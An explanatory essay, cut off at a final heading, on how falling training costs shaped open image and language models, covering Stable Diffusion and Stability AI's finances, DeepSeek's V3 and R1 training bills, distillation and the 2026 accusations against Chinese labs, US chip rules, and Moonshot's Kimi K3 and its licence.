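Most people who wanted a different image model altered Stable Diffusion, which was free, rather than training a new base model from random weights, although the cost of training one fell from $600,000 to $1,890. Some new base models did appear, but MosaicML wanted to sell training services and the Sony team wanted to test a method, and neither set out to replace Stable Diffusion. If cheaper training leads to more open models, a fall that large should have produced many new base models.

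Altering Stable Diffusion takes far less data and computation than training a model from scratch. A user collects pictures of one style, person or subject and briefly continues the training, often saving only a small file of changes (a LoRA) that others can apply to the original model. Users also blend the weights of several altered models. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes an "endless stream" of altered versions on Civitai, a website for sharing them, and companies built on Stable Diffusion. NovelAI's anime model also began as an altered version. A large part of the appeal was pornography, including fake images of real people who had not agreed to it.

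There are few good counts of how often people modified Stable Diffusion. Stability AI says all Stable Diffusion models had been downloaded more than 350 million times by August 2026, but one person may download a model many times and never change it. When Civitai removed Stability AI's newer models from its image-generation service, it listed 563 LoRAs, blends and other derivatives of them, and said people had hardly used them. That count excludes the older versions, which seem to have attracted most of the activity. The evidence is thin, but it fits the earlier argument that a good free model gives other developers less reason to train their own.

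Users became interested in training a new base model when they thought they might lose the old licence terms. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024 with a stricter licence. Civitai banned the model within a week because Civitai's head, Justin Maier, feared that a future owner of the rights could demand fees or force the site to delete models derived from it. Civitai, the image-making company Invoke and the creator of ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models, then announced the Open Model Initiative to build openly licensed models. 404 Media noted that the initiative was mostly a chat server at that stage.

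### What happened to Stability AI

Stability AI raised $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion in the autumn of 2022, soon after the release. A year later it was nearly out of money. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* summarises an internal forecast from October 2023, obtained by Forbes, in which the company expected costs of $153 million and revenue of $11 million for the year. Computing alone would cost $99 million, enough for 165 training runs at the price Mostaque gave for Stable Diffusion.

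The company was training many other models by then and also gave away computing. According to Slashdot's *Stability AI Reportedly Ran Out of Cash To Pay Its Bills*, one outside researcher estimated that a since-cancelled project had received at least $2.5 million worth of it in four months. Data Center Dynamics reports that Stability AI underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July 2023 and did not plan to pay the $7 million due for August. It also owed CoreWeave $600,000.

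Giving the model away made it harder for Stability AI to earn money, since users could run it without paying. But this effect is hard to separate from that of bad management. Talks with Samsung, Snap and Canva failed, and Mostaque admitted that the company only began to focus on revenue in late 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 it lost more than $30 million on revenue of less than $5 million, according to Futurism. Mostaque resigned in March after what Fortune (2024) calls a months-long pressure campaign by investors, and the core team behind Stable Diffusion left too.

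Stable Diffusion 3 came out during this period. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on the model, doesn't give a training cost. It describes a model with 8 billion weights, trained with 5 × 10^22 operations, about a sixth as many as GPT-3. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for a copy of GPT-3, that training would cost about $100,000. Stability AI probably paid several times as much in 2024, with older chips and many trial runs, but the final run would still have cost a tiny fraction of $99 million a year.

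SD3 Medium, the version the public could download, drew bodies so badly that users asked whether it was a joke. Many blamed the removal of sexual images from the training data, though nobody outside Stability AI could confirm this. In its *License Update*, the company admitted that the model had disappointed people and changed the terms again. The model became free for anyone with yearly revenue below $1 million, while larger businesses had to pay to use it in their products.

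By then new investors had rescued the company and made Prem Akkaraju its chief executive. In December 2024 he said that it had "no debt" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). Its British accounts for that year, as Endole presents them, show turnover of £43.9 million but liabilities that exceeded assets by £41.7 million. Both may be accurate, since liabilities include more than loans, but the company was not financially secure.

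In August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced another $76 million from investors including Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies. It now describes itself as a maker of tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, describes this as narrower than the company's earlier aim, and notes that the company disclosed no valuation and still faces copyright lawsuits. Stability AI still releases open-weight models, however. Shortly before the announcement it released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models trained on licensed recordings.

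### Open image models in 2026

Other companies now make the leading open image models. Several of Stable Diffusion's creators, including Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, founded Black Forest Labs in Germany and released FLUX.1 in August 2024. They offered the best version, FLUX.1 [pro], only through a paid service. The public could download FLUX.1 [dev], whose licence restricts commercial use, and a faster, weaker version with a permissive licence. The company released FLUX.2 on much the same terms in late 2025. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image in 2025. In 2024, Stability AI at first offered the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model only as a service, then later released the weights of a model of the same size, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

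These models are much larger than the one that started the trend. The table below lists the sizes of the image models in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (November 2025), and larger ones may have been released since. The table also includes two language models for comparison. The last column shows the memory needed to store the weights at two bytes each. Running an image model takes additional memory for the text encoder and the calculations.

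| Model | Type | Weights | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) | Image | 0.865 billion | 1.7 GB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | Image | 8 billion | 16 GB |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | Image | 12 billion | 24 GB |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Image | 20 billion | 40 GB |
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | Language | 13 billion | 26 GB |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Language | 175 billion | 350 GB |

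Home graphics cards rarely have more than 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so Qwen-Image does not fit on one unless the user stores its weights at lower precision. GPT-3 would need at least five 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

In 2022, image and language models differed much less in training cost than in size. Stable Diffusion cost $300,000 to $600,000 to train, while Rethink Priorities estimated $1.7 million for OPT-175B. MosaicML advertised a price of under $50,000 for its image model and about ten times that, under $500,000, for GPT-3 quality (Venigalla and Li, *Mosaic LLMs*). But GPT-3 had about 200 times as many weights as Stable Diffusion 2. For an ordinary person, the main obstacle to using a free language model was the hardware needed to run it.

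### Why people expected language models to follow

In March 2023 that obstacle became much smaller. Meta had just given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models, and reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. Within days someone posted a link to an unofficial download. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, then published llama.cpp, which shrinks the 13-billion-weight model to just under 8 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. Willison (2023) ran llama.cpp on a laptop and wrote on 11 March, in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, that language models were about to repeat what had happened with images.

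Willison's argument was mostly about what people do with a model once they have it. After Stable Diffusion was released, outside developers added features such as ControlNet, which lets a user set the pose or outline in a picture, and he thought these additions had put Stable Diffusion ahead of its closed rivals. Dozens of open language models had already been released, but he thought none was at once useful, easy to run at home and free to alter.

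Two days later he had an example, when a team at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The training used 52,000 examples and cost less than $600. Others had already got LLaMA to run on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, though on the Raspberry Pi it took ten seconds to produce each piece of a word.

The cost of training gave others similar hope. The Decoder had argued that many companies could afford the $600,000, so the cost would not necessarily keep OpenAI dominant. Clark concluded more generally from MosaicML's results that once a model exists, people quickly find ways to make it smaller and cheaper to train.

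Willison saw that the parallel was incomplete, because Meta's terms ruled out commercial use of LLaMA and Alpaca inherited that restriction. Alpaca was also trained on the outputs of an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbade using such outputs to build a competitor. Willison therefore expected LLaMA to serve mainly as proof that a home computer could run a good language model, and thought that a race to release a fully open one had begun. Four months later, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download.

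The bigger difference was that Stable Diffusion was less far behind the leading closed model than LLaMA was. Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after DALL-E 2 and was close enough in quality to compete with it. LLaMA-13B matched GPT-3, which was nearly three years old, and OpenAI released GPT-4 three days after Willison's post.

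## DeepSeek's low training bills and the use of other models' outputs

Open language models got much closer to closed ones in capability at the end of 2024. In December, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the weights of V3, which it judged comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before it replies and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million and later the extra cost of R1 at $294,000, but both figures cover less than they seem to.

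### What the bills count

DeepSeek estimated the cost of training V3 by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips.

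R1 started from V3's base model, the version of V3 before post-training. DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the journal *Nature*. The paper counts the hours used for an experimental version called R1-Zero, for preparing training examples and for R1 itself.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
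| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

At the $3 an hour that Karpathy paid for H100s, the total would be $8.8 million.

The chip-hours are believable. At six operations per active weight per token, V3's pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To do that in the reported chip-hours, each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, slightly less than the speed assumed earlier for an H100. Epoch AI's estimate of R1's total computation, 4 × 10^24 operations, is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates ten times as much for o1, but calls that figure speculative.

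### What made the training cheap

The main saving in that sum comes from using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights for any one token. Most of the weights belong to small networks called experts. In each layer, a router scores every expert for the current token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

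Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, so its training took about eleven times as many operations. Epoch AI estimates that this training cost $50 million, about nine times DeepSeek's figure for V3, though Epoch AI and DeepSeek priced chips differently.

Using only some experts for each token does not reduce the memory V3 needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At one byte per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes available on a machine with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

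DeepSeek also compressed the model's working memory. To write each new token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones, and it normally stores two long lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each of them. V3 stores one short list c instead, made from the token's internal representation h, and rebuilds the rest when needed:

c = W₁h, key = W₂c, value = W₃c,

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of weights learned in training. (A small extra list records the token's position.) This mostly makes the model cheaper to run, so it explains little of the $5.3 million for pre-training. It matters more for R1, whose training consists largely of writing long answers.

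DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Using 8-bit numbers takes less memory and lets chips do more operations per second, but rounding errors can spoil the training. DeepSeek believed it was the first to show that the method worked for such a large model. It also scheduled the work so that chips calculated while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slow links. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model during training, unlike Meta with OPT-175B.

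R1's additional training cost about 5% as much as V3's. The model attempted problems with answers that a program could check, such as sums and coding exercises, and training made successful attempts more likely. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to judge how well an answer is going. DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question and compared them with one another. An answer with reward r gets the score

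A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. R1-Zero learned this way without any worked examples, and its score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### From a final run to a whole programme

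The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the V3 bill excludes all earlier research and experiments. The bill also excludes part of the final model's cost, because DeepSeek used text from an early R1-type model in V3's post-training and did not count that model's cost. R1's $294,000 leaves out the cost of V3's base model and of trial runs on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

Neither bill includes buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, excluding the building and network, though DeepSeek could reuse them for later models.

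DeepSeek's experiments probably cost much more than its final training runs. If the final runs took the same share of research computing as at the companies Denain and Wu examined (9.6% to 22.6%), the programme that produced V3 and R1 used $26 million to $61 million of computing.

Staff pay is an additional cost. Guo and colleagues name more than 150 contributors to R1, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At those rates, 150 people would cost $15 million to $30 million a year. Senior staff earn more, and many contributors may have spent only part of their time on R1.

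These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a newcomer would need tens of millions of dollars to do what DeepSeek did. That is little compared with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, though it is far more than most universities can spend on one project. The $5.6 million figure had made it seem possible that they could afford it.

### Baidu's change of policy

After DeepSeek released R1's weights, several other Chinese developers began publishing theirs. Baidu is the clearest case, because it had been committed to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason for opening ERNIE 4.5.

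Low training costs cannot directly explain Baidu's decision to give its models away. Baidu had trained a model of GPT-3's class by early 2022, so it could afford to train and release models well before V3. If DeepSeek had spent $50 million on V3 and R1 and still given them away, Baidu would have faced the same free competitor, and customers would have had the same reason to question paying for ERNIE. If DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million but kept both models closed, Baidu would have learned that training could be cheaper, which is a reason to train more models but not to give them away. The reason Baidu gave therefore fits the effect of DeepSeek's example in giving models away much better than the effect of its low costs.

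Cost may still have affected openness indirectly. DeepSeek might have been less willing to give away a model that had cost ten times as much, and it published its methods, which made training cheaper for others. Baidu's case complicates the earlier argument that a good free model gives others less reason to train their own. If a company already trains models and sells access to them, a free rival can make it less valuable to keep weights closed and more attractive to release them. R1 seems to have had this effect in China.

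The effect may not last. Epoch AI is unsure whether Baidu went back to closed weights with ERNIE 5.0.

### How distillation works

DeepSeek also used R1 to improve much smaller models through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original sense of the word, the student copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives token w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

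−Σ p(w) log q(w),

summed over all tokens. Customers of a closed model usually see only the token that the teacher picked, w*, so they reduce −log q(w*) instead. This is ordinary training on text, except that another model wrote the text.

A developer collects questions, has the teacher model answer them, throws out bad answers and trains the student model on the rest. The Stanford team could make Alpaca cheaply this way in 2023 because OpenAI had already paid to train the teacher and Meta the student.

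DeepSeek used longer answers and chose them more strictly. It used an unfinished version of R1 to generate several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, bringing the set to about 4.3 billion tokens. Guo and colleagues trained existing Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on this set for two or three passes. For the Qwen model with 32 billion weights, three passes take about 2.5 × 10^21 operations, which would cost around $4,000 at V3's training speed and rental rate.

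The results for the Qwen models depend heavily on size. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
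| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model is about a twentieth the size of R1, which has 671 billion weights in total, but its AIME score is less than a tenth lower. At four bits per weight, it takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card. The smallest model does well on MATH but fails most AIME problems, so how successful distillation appears depends largely on the test.

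### How far it closes a tenfold gap

Anson Ho, who also led the study behind the threefold catch-up rate, asked in his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computation could keep up. He considered three ways to do so and thought distillation was the most promising.

Inventing better methods did not seem to be enough. Testing a new method takes a great deal of computation, and rich laboratories have more of it. They also pay researchers more. Ho puts early-career research pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, about twice DeepSeek's level even after adjusting for the cost of living. Poorer laboratories have a reason to take risks on methods that save computation, such as DeepSeek's compressed memory, but OpenAI and Google developed reasoning models and scaling laws, which mattered more.

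Followers also benefit from copying the leaders' methods, and several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of o1's release. But the leaders can also copy followers, most easily those that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

Distillation helps the follower more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Ho compared the distilled Qwen models with ordinary ones and found that distillation reduced the pre-training computation needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. Because these estimates differed so much, he trusted neither as a guide to general ability and looked for cases that covered more kinds of test. Olmo 3, an openly developed model, beat the best open models of its size with a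 sixth as much training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, and people comparing GPT-5 directly with GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

Ho concludes that this evidence weakly suggests a severalfold saving, but probably not the tenfold saving the follower needs. The cases measure different things (text in one, weights in the other), so the conclusion cannot be much firmer. Ho describes the R1 models as distilled in the strict sense, with access to R1's probabilities. But Guo and colleagues describe training them on written examples, which makes the result more relevant to a company that can only buy a closed model's answers.

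Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Good reasoning across many kinds of task probably also requires the trial-and-error training that produced R1, and a developer that distills another company's model has to pay for that training itself.

### Why the follower needs a leader

The formula for a developer's lag gives some idea of how much distillation helps. With a catch-up rate of 3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is about ten months behind. If distillation makes its computation four times as effective, the leader's effective budget is only 2.5 times as large, and the lag falls to four months. Fourfold is only one reading of Ho's "several", but any saving of about that size would make the best free models much more recent.

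The follower keeps this advantage only while another developer trains better models and lets it use their outputs. If the leader stops improving, the follower can catch up, but the leader's outputs then can't help it improve further. If the leader hides its models' reasoning or sells its best model only to chosen customers, the lag goes back towards ten months. An open teacher model such as R1 is safer to rely on, since nobody can withdraw weights that others have downloaded, but it only helps a follower reach a level of capability that is already available for free.

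Distillation may also weaken the leader's reason to invest. A company that spends $1 billion on a model has to earn the money back while the model is better than the free ones, and it has much less time to do so if they catch up in four months instead of ten. Ho notes the same danger for copying in general, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow. The leaders' rapidly growing budgets suggest that copying has not discouraged them so far. Still, a follower that uses distillation can train cheaply partly because the leader has spent heavily, so the two costs cannot be treated as independent.

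### Accusations and replies

It is unclear whether DeepSeek's own models owed much to this kind of help. Guo and colleagues admit that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add any such text on purpose. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Just Security concludes that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. That may well be right, but the arithmetic for V3 shows that engineering did cut the computation. No one has published a measurement of how much OpenAI's outputs added.

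In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, in some cases with help from other firms, but outsiders cannot check most of these claims.

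The numbers of exchanges differ too much to treat the three companies alike. Ho uses 10,000 tokens per exchange for MiniMax. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would give 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of the set that DeepSeek made with R1. MiniMax would have over 100 billion, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

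Anthropic accepts that distillation is a normal method and uses it on its own models. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations in a longer debate about what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. Many developers train on text from other models, so the easiest objections to defend are those about false identities and broken terms of service. Ho mentions hearsay that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's outputs, but does not treat it as established.

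The US government then took up the companies' complaints. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, warned of "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar.

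The most specific accusation came in July, within a week of the launch of Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports Kratsios's claim that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand.

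Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before it could plausibly have distilled Fable 5. This is weak evidence, but Kratsios did not publish the evidence for his claim either.

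Some users found that K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that it did so in a significant share of answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but such text can come from the web without a deliberate campaign to collect it.

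Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, supports the general charge against Moonshot better than the specific one. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but its account of that campaign names Claude Opus, an older and weaker line, not Fable. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own. If so, some of the answers in which "K3" called itself Claude may have come from Claude, at least before Moonshot published the weights.

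The September counts are much larger than those in February, though they cover different periods.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

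These counts of exchanges don't measure how much of any model's ability came from Claude, because an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training software, and Z.ai used it to grade and tidy data.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies estimated that the companies had taken billions of tokens since 2024. DeepSeek's V3 used 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training alone, so the claim that distillation is "core" is more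 plausible for post-training than for the whole training process.

### Blocked accounts and a new chip rule

American companies have mostly responded by making distillation harder. Anthropic built software to detect suspicious usage patterns, tightened identity checks and worked on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about attempts to copy their models.

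In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubted in July that such efforts could succeed. Banned users can open new accounts, and Anthropic describes resellers that manage thousands of accounts at once. By November, however, the defences seemed to be slowing some followers. According to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, better safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5. They had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

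If the report is accurate, it is the best evidence so far that these companies depend on the leaders. It would also show that one leader cannot end that dependence by restricting access to its models, because a follower can learn from whichever strong model is easiest to reach.

Followers also need computing power, and the US government has restricted access to it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain data centres outside the United States that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. The threshold is roughly the power of 750 H100 chips, well below the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that guidance dated 1 December gives operators already providing such services until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

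Restrictions on distillation and on rented computing affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation would affect post-training sooner, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. Limits on rented computing would mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed into 2027 for the same reason.

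Engineering may make up for part of the loss, as it did for DeepSeek. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times that size.

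## Kimi K3, a very large open release in 2026

With GLM-5.4, Z.ai tried to get more out of a model of an existing size. Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, had instead built a much larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, four times as many as DeepSeek's V3 and sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. BLOOM needed a public grant and Stable Diffusion had a modest training bill, but K3 was openly released by a company that had raised billions of dollars and could afford a large budget.

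Like V3, K3 consists mostly of experts. In nearly every layer, a router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two more experts process every token. About 104 billion weights are active for each token, according to Moonshot's model card. That is 3.7% of the total, compared with 5.5% for V3.

### What K3 cost

There seems to be no sound public estimate of K3's training cost. When reports put the cost of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at $4.6 million, Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The number is believable as the cost of a single run. Epoch AI estimates that K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $7 million at V3's training speed and rental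 price.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of K3's pre-training cost, but it requires a guess about how much text Moonshot used. If Moonshot used as much as DeepSeek did for V3, the run took 6 × 104 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 9.2 × 10^24 operations, and would cost about $15 million. Training on twice as much text would cost about $30 million. The higher figure is more plausible because a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that developers of open models have been using more text per active weight every year. Neither figure includes post-training. If pre-training took the same share of research computing as final runs did at the companies Denain and Wu examined, the whole programme used roughly $65 million to $315 million of computing.

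Moonshot could afford that. It raised $2 billion in May 2026 in a round led by the investment arm of the delivery company Meituan, bringing its six-month total to $3.9 billion, according to the company blog Dapta. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of that total. In October, Bloomberg reported that a further round valued Moonshot at about $50 billion and that the company planned to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026).

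Moonshot had already trained a capable model cheaply before Kimi K3. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, ranks slightly above Grok 4 on Epoch AI's capability index, although Grok 4 came out six months earlier and used about 86 times as much computation. The comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency, because Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of computation for its ability and K2.5 may have been trained on Claude's outputs.

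Moonshot used its efficiency gains to train a larger model, K3. It reported at launch that changes to the design, data and training recipe made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which was a year older. That is close to the older catch-up rate of 3, though the figure is Moonshot's own. The company could have trained another K2 with 40% of the original computation. Instead, on the assumptions above, it used three to six times as much computation as K2 needed. Pilz and colleagues described this performance effect mainly as an advantage for the leaders, but a well-funded open developer can use it too.

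*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises Moonshot's reason for building such a large model. Most open models had stayed at around a trillion weights while their developers worked on post-training. Moonshot expected models built this way to grow more alike and fall further behind the best closed models. If Moonshot is right, cheaper training will keep producing open models, but keeping them near the frontier will take growing budgets. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for a developer on a fixed budget.

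### What outsiders can do with the weights

K3 is an open-weight model, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for calling it that rather than "open source". The company also published a technical report and three pieces of its training software, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). These help other developers, but nobody could rebuild K3 from them without the training data.

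K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. They would take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, but Moonshot stores most weights in four bits. It simulated the rounding during post-training so that the model adapted to it. Even so, holding K3 would take 65 home graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, or 20 H100s, while Stable Diffusion fitted on one home card.

A single large server can barely run the model. Dell lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible, and CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) says K3's successor, which is the same size, needs about eight of Nvidia's data-centre chips. But Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips.

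The larger number of chips makes sense for a company with many users. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, so if the chips process 56 tokens at once, each expert processes one token on average. Loading an expert's weights from memory takes the same time whether one token uses them or fifty, so the cost per user falls as more people share the machine. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves room for those users. Renting 64 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs about $1.7 million a year, and the newest chips have higher hourly rates.

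Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few customers to run K3 on their own equipment. Modifying the model takes even more memory than running it, so hobbyists cannot modify it as they did Stable Diffusion. Most users of the open version will go through a hosting company. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Customers can choose a host in a country they trust.

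Developers can also use an open model to generate training data for other models, as DeepSeek did with R1. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own open-weight model, Inkling, according to Fortune (2026).

### A licence aimed at hosting companies

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 under a slightly modified MIT licence. The standard licence allows almost any use, but Moonshot added a requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2".

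The K3 licence is much stricter for companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 consecutive months. They must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The limit applies to the whole group's revenue, not just revenue from K3, so Amazon or Microsoft would exceed it within hours. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform reselling models is already over it. A bank or manufacturer of any size can still use K3 internally without an agreement, as long as no part of its group sells access to models.

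K3 is so large that only companies with data centres can serve it to many people, and there are few enough of these companies for Moonshot to negotiate with each. Stability AI lacked this advantage with Stable Diffusion. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot has sought revenue-sharing deals with large American cloud companies and that the Chinese firm Chinasoft International says it has signed one.

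Moonshot's change of licence shows that a developer with rising costs can tighten its terms without closing its models. As its models became more expensive, the company kept publishing the weights but asked for more in return. Two licences are too few to establish a pattern, and Moonshot has other reasons to seek revenue because it is preparing to sell shares.

### How near K3 came to the frontier

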